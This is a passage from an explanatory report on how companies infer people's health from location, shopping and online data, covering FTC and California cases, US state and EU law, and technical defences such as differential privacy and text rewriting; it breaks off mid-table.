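Location data can be used similarly. Apps often sell ad space in automated auctions. Each bidder receives the phone's advertising ID, which lets companies recognise the device across apps, and the phone's precise location if the owner has turned on location sharing. The Federal Register's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes how the data broker Mobilewalla kept this information and sorted phones into segments by where they had been. One alleged segment consisted of women who had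 visited pregnancy centres, according to AdExchanger's *Reflecting On The FTC's Latest Settlements With Sellers Of Sensitive Location Data*.

### Gravy Analytics

In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against another location broker, Gravy Analytics, and its subsidiary Venntel, which sold data to government customers. The companies settled without admitting or denying most of the allegations.

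The FTC's *Complaint* cites Gravy's claim to process over 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices. Each signal was precise to about a metre, enough to tell which room someone was in. Gravy bought the data from other suppliers and, according to the FTC, did not properly check that people had consented. One supplier's app asked for location access with the message "Let's get you some cash" and did not mention data brokers.

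Gravy offered more than 1,100 segments and claimed to have placed over 250 million devices in at least one. The "New Parents/Expecting" segment included people who attended birthing or breastfeeding classes. Others included "Women's Health" and "Elder Care Interest". For one customer, Gravy listed the phones present at events about breast cancer.

These segments relied on where people had been, and the complaint does not report how many of those people had the condition. Even a location accurate to the metre can lead to a wrong health inference. A midwife attends birthing classes for work, and many people at a breast cancer event may be relatives or fundraisers.

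The lists identified phones by advertising ID instead of by the owner's name. But other brokers sell services that match these IDs to names and addresses, and a phone's location at night usually shows where its owner lives.

The FTC charged Gravy with three unfair practices: selling data about visits to sensitive places, using location data without verifying consent, and selling sensitive inferences drawn from that data. All five commissioners supported the settlement, but Ferguson (2024) rejected the third charge in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He argued that the law restricts how companies obtain data, not what they conclude from it. For example, a private investigator may watch someone enter a hospital, conclude that the person is ill and sell that conclusion to a client.

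Ferguson also considered the FTC's list of sensitive traits arbitrary because it included attending a protest, a public act, but not owning a gun. He would treat an inference like the data behind it and require consent for both.

The comparison with an investigator leaves out scale. An investigator follows one person at a time, and the cost limits how often people hire one. Gravy offered its customers at least three years of past location data and a tool that listed the phones recorded at a chosen place. Ferguson's consent rule would protect people only if they understood what they were agreeing to, and people who share their location to find nearby shops are unlikely to expect anyone to infer a pregnancy from it. His view matters more because he went on to chair the FTC. *Data Categories and Surveillance Pricing* (Dissent, 2025), a blog post from June 2025, relayed a law firm's assessment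 that he was sceptical of labelling categories of data as sensitive without a clear basis in statute.

The FTC (2025) made the order final that January. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the companies have to:

- stop selling or using data about visits to sensitive locations, including hospitals, doctors' offices, family planning centres and addiction clinics
- keep a record of consent for the location data they use
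- delete location data collected without consent, along with any segments or models built from it, unless they obtain consent or make the data anonymous or non-sensitive

The order has exceptions for national security and some law enforcement uses. It also restricts data about places more than conclusions about health. A park that hosts a breast cancer fundraiser is not on the list of sensitive locations, so Gravy could perhaps still sell a list of the phones detected there if their owners had consented to location tracking.

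Hackers obtained the data before the deadline for deleting it. In early January 2025, they posted samples online and threatened to publish the rest unless Gravy paid a ransom by January 24. They claimed to have several terabytes, according to eDiscovery Today (2025), and Gravy confirmed the breach. A month earlier, Ferguson had written that the theft of such data "would be catastrophic to the consumer".

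The leaked files listed 15,396 apps that appeared to be sources of the data. In that list, heise online's *Apparent data leak at position data collector Gravy Analytics* counted 26 entries related to pregnancy. A record that a phone has such an app is itself health information. Sherman (2025) notes in *These Pregnancy Apps May Be Sources for a Location Data Broker* that someone who stops using one after two months may appear to have had an abortion.

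The makers of these apps may not have known where the data went. Several companies on the list, including Tinder and Grindr, denied any relationship with Gravy. Sherman suggests that code from other companies inside the apps may have collected the locations, or that bidders in ad auctions may have kept them.

### Healthline and Datamasters

California has acted against a website that revealed what its visitors were reading and a broker that sold patient lists. In July 2025, Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million over claims that it had kept sharing data with advertisers after readers opted out. The data included article titles, some of which suggested that the reader had a particular diagnosis. *California Raises the Stakes* (National Law Review, 2025) describes an investigator who read a page about Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and then saw ads for Crohn's drugs.

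Greenberg Traurig's *California CCPA Settlement* calls the Healthline settlement the first US privacy case in which a company paid a fine for disclosing inferred sensitive information rather than explicit health information. The state did not have to show that any reader was ill. Healthline can no longer share article titles that suggest a diagnosis.

Datamasters, a Texas broker, sold contact details for people listed by illness. The table shows some of the lists described in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025).

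| List | Postal addresses | Phone numbers | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 435,245 | 247,113 | 86,758 |
| Addiction | 133,142 | 72,579 | 51,282 |
| Bladder control | 857,449 | 412,623 | 181,273 |

Datamasters advertised its consumer mailing lists from $40 per thousand names when a customer bought 5,000, or $200 in total. It got its data from other suppliers, and the order does not explain how anyone determined who was ill. Some people may have reported an illness in a survey, and others may have been listed because of what they bought.

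The company paid a $45,000 fine for failing to register as a data broker, not for selling lists of patients. It also had to stop selling Californians' data, but the order does not prevent it from selling lists of people with Alzheimer's in other states.

Californians can ask all data brokers to delete their information with a single request through a state platform that opened in 2026. The state's privacy agency, now called CalPrivacy, says it has brought more than a dozen actions against brokers (CalPrivacy, 2026).

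### Documented and feared harms

The best-documented harms come from advertising and exposure. The FTC's complaint against Gravy describes a broker that sent ads about abortion and its alternatives to the phones of "abortion-minded women", meaning those who had been in or near reproductive health clinics. Massachusetts took action against that broker. Another group aimed ads at visitors to Planned Parenthood and similar clinics, and some of these ads led to websites promoting a scientifically unsupported way to reverse an abortion. People saw the group's ads 14.3 million times, but the complaint does not show how many women acted on them.

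The complaint also describes a Catholic priest who had to resign after a group used location data to identify him and reveal his visits to LGBTQ+ venues. The same method could also expose visits to an addiction clinic.

There is much less evidence for insurance, credit, employment and pricing. KFF Health News' *Profiles For Sale* warns that insurers and employers can buy health scores based on people's purchases, and that a score suggesting chronic illness could keep someone from getting a cheap loan or a job, but it does not identify anyone to whom this happened. An executive at the analytics company SAS told KFF that insurers use such scores to predict who might join a diabetes class or how many customers will need hip replacements. His company sells to those insurers, so his account is not independent.

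*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* cites the use of purchased personal data to decide who qualifies for public benefits, but does not specify whether health inferences affected those decisions. Neither the complaint against Gravy nor the order against Datamasters describes anyone who lost insurance, credit or a job, or paid a higher price, because of an inferred illness.

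Such cases would be hard to find even if they were common, because applicants may never learn that a lender or employer used a health score.

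## Laws that cover inferred health data in the United States and Europe

In the United States, the legal protection of inferred health data depends mostly on who inferred it. The main health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, binds health insurers, most health-care providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. A hospital that estimates a patient's risk of depression from Facebook posts therefore has to keep the result confidential, while an advertiser that makes the same estimate usually does not.

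*Redescribing Health Privacy* (Pasquale, 2014) describes a woman who looked up several diseases online, including multiple sclerosis (MS), and joined a service that recommends doctors. A registration form on one of the sites linked this activity to her name. The marketing company KBM Group obtained the data and sold it to MS Lifelines, a support network owned by two drug companies. She first had reason to suspect the sale when she received publicity for an event for people with MS. HIPAA did not protect her because the data had not come from a doctor or insurer.

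Even medical records can legally reach people who will use them against a patient. Pasquale also describes Paula Shelton, who had taken an antidepressant to help her sleep and a blood pressure drug for swollen ankles. Humana refused to cover her and her husband because of these prescriptions, and other insurers turned them down too. HIPAA allows a health insurer to require access to an applicant's records as a condition of enrolment. Since 2014, the Affordable Care Act has required health insurers to accept applicants regardless of their health, but the rule does not cover life insurance.

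### Decisions based on predicted illness

Horvitz and Mulligan note that US credit-reporting agencies generally may not supply medical information for decisions about jobs, credit or housing. However, the Fair Credit Reporting Act defines medical information as information that comes from a health-care provider or the consumer, and a lender could argue that a score calculated from a shop's sales records comes from neither.

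The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people whom an employer wrongly believes to be disabled, but Horvitz and Mulligan pointed out in 2015 that it does not cover a predisposition to a future disability. Two federal appeals courts have since taken a similar view. In *Shell v. BNSF Railway* (2019), a railway refused to hire an obese man because it feared he would develop sleep apnoea, diabetes or heart disease. The court ruled against him because the railway did not believe he already had any of these conditions. In *EEOC v. STME* (2019), another court ruled against a massage therapist whose employer had fired her because it feared she would catch Ebola on a trip to Ghana.

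An employer who rejects an applicant because a model predicts that they will have Parkinson's disease in ten years could make the same argument. The argument would be weaker if the model detected existing disease, as White and colleagues' Parkinson's classifier probably does, because the employer would then be treating the applicant as already ill.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act was meant to protect people predisposed to illness by prohibiting employers and health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genetic tests or a family history of disease. Horvitz and Mulligan objected that a model could infer the same predisposition from other data. The act's definition of genetic information still depends on tests and family history, so a score based on searches about a mother's breast cancer might count as family history, but one based on cursor movements would not.

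### Washington's definition of health data

The Washington State Legislature passed the *Washington My Health My Data Act* in 2023 to protect health data that HIPAA does not cover. The act defines "consumer health data" as personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health status. Examples include diagnoses, symptoms and prescribed medicines. The definition also covers information that a company derives from non-health data to link a person to any of these, "by any means, including algorithms or machine learning".

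The act also defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive", so a company that already has someone's shopping records needs permission to draw a health conclusion from them. This definition avoids Ferguson's objection in the Gravy Analytics case that the federal law restricts how companies obtain data but not what they conclude from it.

The act does not cover ordinary shopping data until a company uses them in this way. The table shows examples from guidance in *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2025).

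| Information | Is it consumer health data? |
|---|---|
| Purchases of toilet paper or deodorant | Not ordinarily |
| An app's record of someone's digestion | Yes |
| Purchases of prescribed medicine | Yes |
| Purchases of non-prescription medicine | Only if the company infers a health status from them |
| A pregnancy score based on shopping | Yes |

Some lawyers describe the act more broadly. In Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), the law firm Miller Nash claims that purchase histories for supplements are "now routinely treated as protected health data". The attorney general's guidance does not support this claim for a shop that only records the sale.

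### Consent for a pregnancy score

The last example in the table is recognisably Target's pregnancy score, although the guidance does not name the company. Target's use of code numbers would not exempt it, because the act covers any persistent identifier that a company can link to a person. To run the same programme in Washington today, a shop would have to meet these conditions:

- Before calculating the score, it would need the shopper's opt-in consent for a stated purpose, unless the score was necessary for something she had requested. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and neither does closing a pop-up.
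- Before sharing the score with another company, it would need a separate consent.
- Before selling the score, it would need a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year.
- If the shopper asked, it would have to show her the score, list the companies that had received it, and delete it.

Target's marketers wanted to identify pregnant customers secretly, which a shop cannot do if it must first ask for their consent. The due dates in a baby-shower registry are also health data, so a shop would need further consent to train a model on them if it had not disclosed that purpose.

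A shop might try to avoid the act by predicting who will buy diapers instead of who is pregnant, though both predictions could select almost the same women. The act applies when a company processes data to "associate or identify" a person with a health condition, and the shop could argue that its model only forecasts sales. The attorney general's guidance does not address this argument.

The act protects relatives better than phone permissions do. If a company inferred a sister-in-law's pregnancy from someone's calendar, as PRIVA-SEE did, it would need the sister-in-law's consent because the inference is about her. In practice, she would probably never learn of the inference.

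Even with people's consent, nobody may set up a virtual boundary within 2,000 feet of a health-care facility to track patients, collect their health data or send them health-related ads. This rule would cover the kind of advertising aimed at visitors to abortion clinics that the Gravy complaint describes.

The other rules depend on people understanding what they agree to. *The Pixel Problem* (Elliott and Watkins, 2026) reports a state survey in which 47% of respondents said they had never given informed consent to an institution that handles their personal information, and another 25% were unsure. The survey received over 700 responses, according to the *Data Privacy Hub* of the Washington State Attorney General's Office. Residents chose whether to take part, so the survey may overrepresent people who worry about privacy.

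### Exemptions and lawsuits

The act does not apply to:

- data already covered by HIPAA
- research that an ethics board or similar body oversees
- publicly available information
- de-identified data
- government agencies
- data governed by federal credit-reporting and financial privacy laws, or by the state's insurance privacy rules

The act also excludes people "acting in an employment context" from its definition of a consumer. This exclusion and the financial exemptions make the act weakest in employment, credit and insurance, where a health score could do the most damage. The financial exemptions cover only data that certain other laws govern, so a bank that buys health scores for advertising might still need consent.

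Washington's My Health My Data Act has exceptions for preventing fraud and security breaches, but none for preventing suicide. A social network that scans Washington residents' posts for suicide risk would need their consent, or would have to argue that the scan is necessary for a service they requested.

The attorney general and private individuals can sue under Washington's My Health My Data Act, because a breach of the act automatically counts as a breach of the state's Consumer Protection Act. According to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025), people from outside Washington can also sue if a company collects their health data in the state. Elliott and Watkins report that remedies can include actual damages, legal fees and up to $25,000 in triple damages per violation.

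Private claimants also have to prove actual injury, as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Cannabis Retailer Sued Under My Health My Data Act* notes. Under the Consumer Protection Act, the injury must be to "business or property". A woman whose family learned of her pregnancy from a shop's coupons might have suffered only distress, which would probably not qualify.

The first private suit under Washington's My Health My Data Act, *Maxwell v. Amazon*, began in February 2025. Keller Rohrback's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that Amazon collected users' locations through its advertising software in many other companies' apps. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Amazon Faces Lawsuit Under Washington's My Health My Data Privacy Law* questions whether these data meet the act's definition of consumer health data, because the complaint does not allege that Amazon identified places such as clinics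 or connected the locations to an individual.

A later suit targets the companies behind Uncle Ike's, a Seattle-area marijuana retailer, over tracking code on a website that took orders. In *Washington Marijuana Retailer Sued Under My Health My Data Act for Website Pixel Use*, Castic and Slater consider the suit's health-data claim more developed than earlier ones, which seemed to them like an afterthought.

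In May 2025, lawyers were still waiting for a court to interpret the act, according to Law360's *Maxwell et al v. Amazon.com Inc* (2025). Benesch's *Emerging Enforcement Trends in Digital Health Data Privacy* (2026) discussed the Amazon case in August 2026 without mentioning a ruling. Both suits concern data that software captured from apps or a website, so neither would necessarily settle how the act applies to a score that a model calculates.

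Parents sued under an older Washington privacy law, alleging that data about their browsing on Seattle Children's Hospital's website had reached Facebook's parent company. Law360's *Wash. Justices Say Privacy Act Doesn't Bar Hospital Pixel Use* reports that they lost in the state's Supreme Court in October 2026. The ruling did not concern the My Health My Data Act.

The Washington State Legislature's *Review of enforcement actions under the Washington my health my data act* requires a review that counts complaints and settlements and reports the average settlement. These figures would show how often people use the act, but not how many companies make inferences about people's health without asking them.

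### Other states

Nevada's law is the closest to Washington's and also covers health data inferred from non-health data. The table is based on Elliott and Watkins's summary of the state laws.

| State | Main rule for health data | Can individuals sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Opt-in consent to collect or share; signed authorisation to sell | Yes |
| Nevada | Opt-in consent to collect or share; written authorisation to sell | No |
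| Connecticut | Consent to process or sell | No |
| Maryland | Consent to collect or share; no sale even with consent | No |
| Texas | Consent to process | No |
| California | Right to limit use and to opt out of sale | Only for data breaches |

Maryland's ban on sales may protect people better than Washington's authorisation requirement, since a company cannot persuade someone to waive the ban. But the ban relies on the state to discover violations and bring cases. New York's legislature passed a health privacy bill in January 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December.

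Washington has no general privacy law, as WilmerHale's *Washington Attorney General Publishes First Data Privacy Report* (2026) notes. In states without a law on consumer health data, people depend mainly on general consumer protection law, which the FTC used against Gravy.

### Article 9 in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to hospitals, shops and social networks. Unless an exception applies, Article 9 prohibits processing special-category data, which include data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The regulation's introductory text includes "disease risk" in health data, whatever the source. A prediction that someone will develop Parkinson's can therefore count as health data, although acting on it might not violate US disability law.

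The exceptions include:

- the person's explicit consent
- data that the person has "manifestly made public"
- medical care, public health and some research
- protecting someone's life when that person is unable to consent

The last exception may help explain why Facebook excluded the EU when it expanded its suicide classifier in 2017, since someone writing a post can usually give or refuse consent.

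Article 9 does not explicitly address information that someone could work out from other data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this question in August 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. These could include the name of a spouse or partner, which is not special-category data by itself but can suggest that the official is gay. The court held that Article 9 covers data that can reveal sexual orientation through "comparison or deduction".

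In C-21/23, decided in October 2024, the court applied this reasoning to health. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacist needed customers' consent to process their health data. The court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had thought the orders revealed too little about a customer's health with certainty to count as health data, partly because people buy medicine for others.

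The court disagreed with him, reasoning that an order links a medicine and its uses to an identifiable person, even if the customer is only probably the one who will take it. Under Washington state law, by contrast, a record of a non-prescription purchase becomes health data only when the company infers something about the customer's health from it.

### Whether all data become sensitive

Critics of this broad reading object that almost any data can reveal something sensitive. A surname may suggest ethnicity, and a photograph may show a wheelchair. Merchant and colleagues found that religious words in Facebook posts were associated with diabetes, so even a post containing "pray" might count as health data.

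A company can process ordinary personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh, but this is not enough for special-category data. If every shopping history were special-category data, a supermarket would need explicit consent or another exception to keep one. People would face many more consent requests, and regulators would have to choose which violations to pursue.

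The rulings do not require such an extreme result, because in both cases one fact fairly directly implied another. The word "pray" is very weak evidence of whether a particular person has diabetes, and the court has not decided how strong a statistical link must be. Accuracy does not reliably limit Article 9 either, because the court said in a 2023 case involving Meta (C-252/21) that the article can apply whether or not the revealed information is correct.

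The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a similar law, treats an inference as special-category data if an organisation is deliberately trying to infer something sensitive, even when the inference is statistically weak. This is close to Washington's approach. A shop could record sales of unscented lotion without special permission, but a score predicting whether a customer is pregnant would be protected even if most of the predictions were wrong.

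A test based on intention is weak because data can reveal illness without anyone intending it. A leaked list of medicine orders exposes customers' health information even if the pharmacy never analysed it. The court's reading protects the list even before any analysis.

### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A draft leaked earlier that month would have limited most of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have largely undone the two rulings. The Commission left that limit out of the published proposal.

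The proposal would add an exception for special-category data that remain in AI systems or their training data. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to prevent the data from appearing in the system's outputs or reaching other companies. A firm that deliberately collected patients' posts to train a depression classifier would have difficulty meeting the first condition.

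Another proposed change could matter more for health inferences. Information would not count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another company could identify them. A firm with pseudonymous search histories might then argue that the GDPR does not apply to the health scores it calculates from them. Lermen's tests suggest that language models are making it easier to identify people from pseudonymous data, which would also change what counts as reasonable means.

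The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on a text before the proposal can become law. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged them to reject the new definition of personal data. The authorities were more favourable to the AI exception but asked for clearer limits and safeguards.

### A depression score from public posts

The two approaches differ most clearly when the original data are public. Suppose a company calculates a depression score for everyone who posts publicly on a social network, without asking them.

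| Question | Washington | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Are the posts protected as health data? | Probably not, because they are public | Possibly, but an exception covers data people clearly made public |
| Is the score protected? | Probably | Yes |
| What would the company need? | Opt-in consent | Explicit consent or another exception |
| Could a social network use the score to target ads? | With consent | No, even with consent |
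| Could a person claim for distress alone? | Probably not | Yes |

The Washington answers are less certain because the company could argue that the act's treatment of public information excludes the whole analysis, which uses only public posts. But the score itself was never public, and the act's definition of health data expressly includes what an algorithm derives from other information. Covering the score fits the purpose of the act better, although the act's text does not settle the question.

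In Europe, the exception for public data is narrow. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 (C-446/21) that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation for personalised advertising. Someone who posts publicly about holidays and homework has revealed even less about depression, so a company that infers a depression score from those posts could hardly claim that the person had made the score public. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, bans using the score for ads.

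The right to compensation in Europe also extends to inferences that upset people without costing them money. Austrian Post used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies from social and demographic data. One man, offended that it had linked him to a particular party, sought €1,000. In C-300/21 (2023), the Court of Justice held that a claimant must prove some harm, but that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. A person upset by a false depression score could rely on the same ruling.

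Neither law would do much to restrict a private individual who pastes a former partner's posts into a chatbot and asks whether the former partner is depressed. Washington's consent rules apply to companies and other legal entities, and the GDPR exempts purely personal activities. The company that runs the chatbot may have its own duties, but the former partner is unlikely to know which company to ask.

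## Technical protections and what each one stops

The law does little to stop someone from pasting a former partner's posts into a chatbot, but the former partner could rewrite the posts before publishing them. Technical measures like this can work without a court or a regulator. How well they work depends on the threat:

- Membership: someone learns that a person's record is in a dataset.
- Linkage: someone attaches a person's name to a record.
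- Inference: someone estimates a person's health from data the person still produces, such as posts, searches or cursor movements.

Learning that a person is in a dataset reveals their diagnosis if everyone in the dataset has the same disease. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of studies that publish how common each genetic variant is among patients with a disease. Someone who already has a person's DNA can use a statistical technique from forensic science to work out whether that person was one of the patients, although researchers had assumed that such averages protected individuals.

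### Removing names and k-anonymity

Removing names often doesn't prevent linkage, as the AOL and Netflix releases showed. A stronger measure is k-anonymity. The publisher of a dataset picks the facts an outsider might know, such as age and postal code, and makes them vaguer until every record matches at least k − 1 others on those facts. The invented dataset below has eight records and a k of 4.

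| Age | Postal code | Illnesses of the four people |
|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | Starts with 981 | Asthma, depression, diabetes, none |
| 60–69 | Starts with 981 | Parkinson's, Parkinson's, Parkinson's, Parkinson's |

An outsider who knows that a 64-year-old neighbour is in the dataset can't tell which of the four records is hers, but learns her diagnosis anyway because all four people have Parkinson's. Dwork and Roth describe a more realistic case in which an urgent-care centre's records for one day may contain only a few diagnoses, so anyone who saw a neighbour go in can narrow down the neighbour's diagnosis.

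A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires at least l different illnesses in each group. This helps, but if l is 2, three of the four people could still have Parkinson's, and an outsider would be right to put the neighbour's chance of having it at 75%.

Detailed histories are harder to protect than short tables. A few ratings could single out a Netflix subscriber, so the company would have had to blur most ratings to make each record match several others. Free text is harder still, because any phrase can help identify the writer. Lermen's team points out that k-anonymity comes from work on structured databases and does not account for language models that match people through what they write.

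### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change what a data holder publishes. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, defines it for a procedure K that includes some randomness. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

In other words, every result must be almost as likely without the person's record as with it. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities have to be. If ε is 0, they must be equal, so the results can't depend on the data at all. If ε is 0.1, they can differ by up to about 10%, and if ε is 1, by up to a factor of about 2.7.

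Suppose 40 of a clinic's patients have the sickle cell trait, including Mr X. An outsider asks how many patients have the trait, and then how many patients not named X have it. The exact answers, 40 and 39, reveal that Mr X has it. Dwork and Roth call this a differencing attack.

The clinic can prevent it by adding random noise to its answers. According to *Inferential or Differential* (2012), a count meets the definition if the noise follows a Laplace distribution, in which small values are common and large ones are rare:

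published count = true count + noise, where noise ~ Laplace(1/ε)

The clinic might then answer 42 or 37 instead of 40. The table shows how ε affects accuracy and privacy. The last column is for an outsider who already knows about every other patient and initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Mr X has the trait.

| ε | 95% of answers are within | Most the outsider's 50% can rise to |
|---|---|---|
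| 0.1 | 30 of the true count | 52% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 62% |
| 1 | 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 99% |

Each additional answer weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. An outsider who asked the same question 100 times, with fresh noise at an ε of 0.5 each time, could average the answers and typically be off by only about 0.3. The total ε would be 50, which gives hardly any protection, so the clinic has to limit how many questions it answers. Dwork calls the choice of ε a "social question", partly because people appear in many databases over a lifetime.

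Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy, according to the US standards agency NIST. NIST warns that a lack of standards makes adoption harder, for example when a software vendor promises that re-identification will be impossible. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's final guidance on judging such promises.

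### Dwork's smoking example

Differential privacy protects against membership and linkage attacks on what a data holder publishes, but not against inference. Dwork illustrates this with Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums rise whether or not she took part, because the insurer needs only the finding and the fact that she smokes. In a starker example from *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), a 1954 study harms a smoker born decades later.

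Dwork does not count this as a failure. The finding could also help Mary by persuading her to quit, and such findings are the purpose of medical research. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) similarly argues that an unwanted inference is a privacy breach only if including the person's own data caused it. Under a stricter definition that protected Mary from the inference, the researchers would have to suppress the finding that smoking causes cancer. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) notes that the only simple way to ensure nobody learns anything about an individual is to collect or use no data.

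*Inferential or Differential* objects that an accurate conclusion about someone can harm them even if it comes entirely from other people's records. It also shows that adding noise to the counts barely affects such conclusions when the counts are large. If 3,000 of 10,000 people with a certain pattern of posts have depression, changing each count by up to 6 still leaves the rate between 29.9% and 30.1%.

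Dwork's definition of differential privacy suits a hospital or census bureau, which promises to protect the people in its data. It doesn't protect a shopper whom Target scored for pregnancy using what it had learned from women in its baby-shower registry. Her score would have been much the same if Target had trained its model with differential privacy.

The noise also affects small studies more than large companies, and would hardly affect a company with millions of users. The Facebook study that linked religious language to diabetes had only 49 patients with the disease, so noise of 6 would change that count by 12%.

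### Training where the data are

Some systems avoid collecting the training data in one place. A phone can train a model on its owner's data without sending anything out. In federated learning, many phones train a shared model together:

- A server sends the current model to the phones.
- Each phone trains the model briefly on its own data and sends back only the changes, called an update.
- The server averages the updates, giving more weight to phones with more data, and starts again with the improved model.

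If phone i has nᵢ of the n training examples, the averaging step is:

new model = old model + Σ (nᵢ / n) × updateᵢ

A company could use federated learning to train a Parkinson's classifier on typing and cursor data that never leave people's devices. The company would hold no central file of records to leak or to link to names. But the model updates that the devices send can still reveal information about people. *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (2019) lists gradients, which are used to compute such updates, among the data that can show whether someone was in a training set. Adding differentially private noise to the updates reduces this risk.

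None of this protects the person whom the finished model scores. The company can run the model on anyone whose typing it can observe, including people whose phones took no part in the training. Running the model on the phone protects its owner only if the score stays there too. If an app sends back the score, the company learns that the person probably has Parkinson's, even though the raw data stay private.

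### Decoy searches

People can also change the data they produce. TrackMeNot, a browser add-on, sends decoy queries to a search engine to make the real ones harder to pick out. *TrackMeNot* (2011) considers an opponent who sees the mixed search history and tries to filter out the decoys by estimating how likely each query is to be one.

Filtering out decoy searches can work fairly well. *It wasn't me! Plausible Deniability in Web Search* (2016) cites research that identified 45.3% of TrackMeNot queries and 51.6% of queries from a similar tool, GooPIR, by comparing them with the user's known search history. It also cites evidence that decoys about subjects that don't interest the user protect better than random ones.

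*Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) found its own decoys harder for classifiers to detect than TrackMeNot's, but the test of its own decoys used only 370 queries. The real queries in the TrackMeNot test came from the 2006 AOL release, so the classifiers may have partly learned to tell old searches from newer decoys.

Even undetectable decoy queries would give limited protection against health inferences, because the real queries remain in the search history. If 10 of a person's 100 queries mention a symptom, adding 100 decoys on other subjects reduces the share from 10% to 5%. This would weaken one feature of the Parkinson's classifier built on Bing searches, but it would not change the most informative feature of the pancreatic cancer model, the number of different symptoms a person had searched for. Decoys that mention symptoms would hide the real symptom queries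 better, but they could also cause a healthy person to be classified as likely ill.

### Noise that misleads a classifier

Carefully chosen changes can mislead a classifier with much less disruption. In *AttriGuard*, Jia and Gong (2018) tried to stop a model from predicting which of 25 cities people had lived in from their ratings of apps on Google Play. Their software trains its own classifier and, for each city, finds the smallest set of rating changes that would make the classifier predict that city. It then applies one of these sets at random. The changes also tend to fool an opponent's classifier, because the two learn similar patterns.

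Changing about four ratings per user cut a neural network's accuracy at inferring the user's city from 39% to about 10%, no better than always guessing the most common city. The average user had rated 23 apps. Local differential privacy, in which people add noise to their own data before sharing them, needed far more noise for the same result. An attacker who tried to remove the noise lost accuracy more slowly, but still fell towards 10% as the number of changes grew.

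Jia and Gong tested cities, not illnesses, and app ratings are easy to fake. Purchases and movements are harder to change.

*My Mouse, My Rules* (2021) tested noise on cursor movements and presents a browser extension that inserts a false cursor position, a fraction of a pixel away, between each pair of real ones. In *DiDOTS*, Woszczyk and Demetriou (2024) tested protection against inferring an actual illness, dementia, from speech transcripts. They trained a small language model to paraphrase the transcripts, and the paraphrasing removed about 95% of interjections such as "um" and 58% of adverbs.

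Both studies also trained a classifier on protected data. A company could usually do the same by installing the protective tool and generating its own examples. The cursor results are AUCs, and the dementia results are F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity and reach 1 for a perfect classifier.

| What the classifier infers | No protection | Protected data | Protected data, retrained classifier |
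|---|---|---|---|
| Age, from cursor movements | 0.71 | About 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Gender, from cursor movements | 0.65 | About 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Dementia, from speech transcripts | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Retraining the classifier restored about half of its advantage over guessing for age and nearly 90% for gender. *My Mouse, My Rules* calls the noise a robust countermeasure, which is hard to accept for gender. Websites can also tell the extension's fake movements from real ones, although no major tracking company filtered them out at the time.

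The cursor noise would probably not hide a tremor. Noise of a quarter of a pixel was enough to defeat the original age and gender classifiers, but White and Horvitz looked for back-and-forth movements of up to 15 pixels. A tremor detector could ignore movements as small as the noise.

For dementia, retraining recovered almost two-thirds of the lost F1 score. The paraphrases kept most of the meaning, with a similarity score of 0.85 out of 1. Transcripts without hesitations would be fine for a voice assistant, but a doctor might want to see the hesitations.

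### Rewriting posts

In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants who edited text by hand to prevent an inference often changed the text's meaning without preventing the inference. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal identifiers, was also ineffective, though its makers designed it for a different task.

Language models do better because they can check whether personal attributes can still be inferred from a text. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model that runs on the user's computer, so private text does not have to be sent to a company for rewriting. The model guesses personal attributes from a text, rewrites the text to remove the clues, and repeats the process for up to five rounds.

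The test used 723 comments by invented people, labelled with eight attributes such as age, location and income. A larger model, GLM-5, tried to infer these attributes. It also scored how much of the meaning remained, with the original text set at 1.

| Version of the comments | Attributes inferred correctly | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 |
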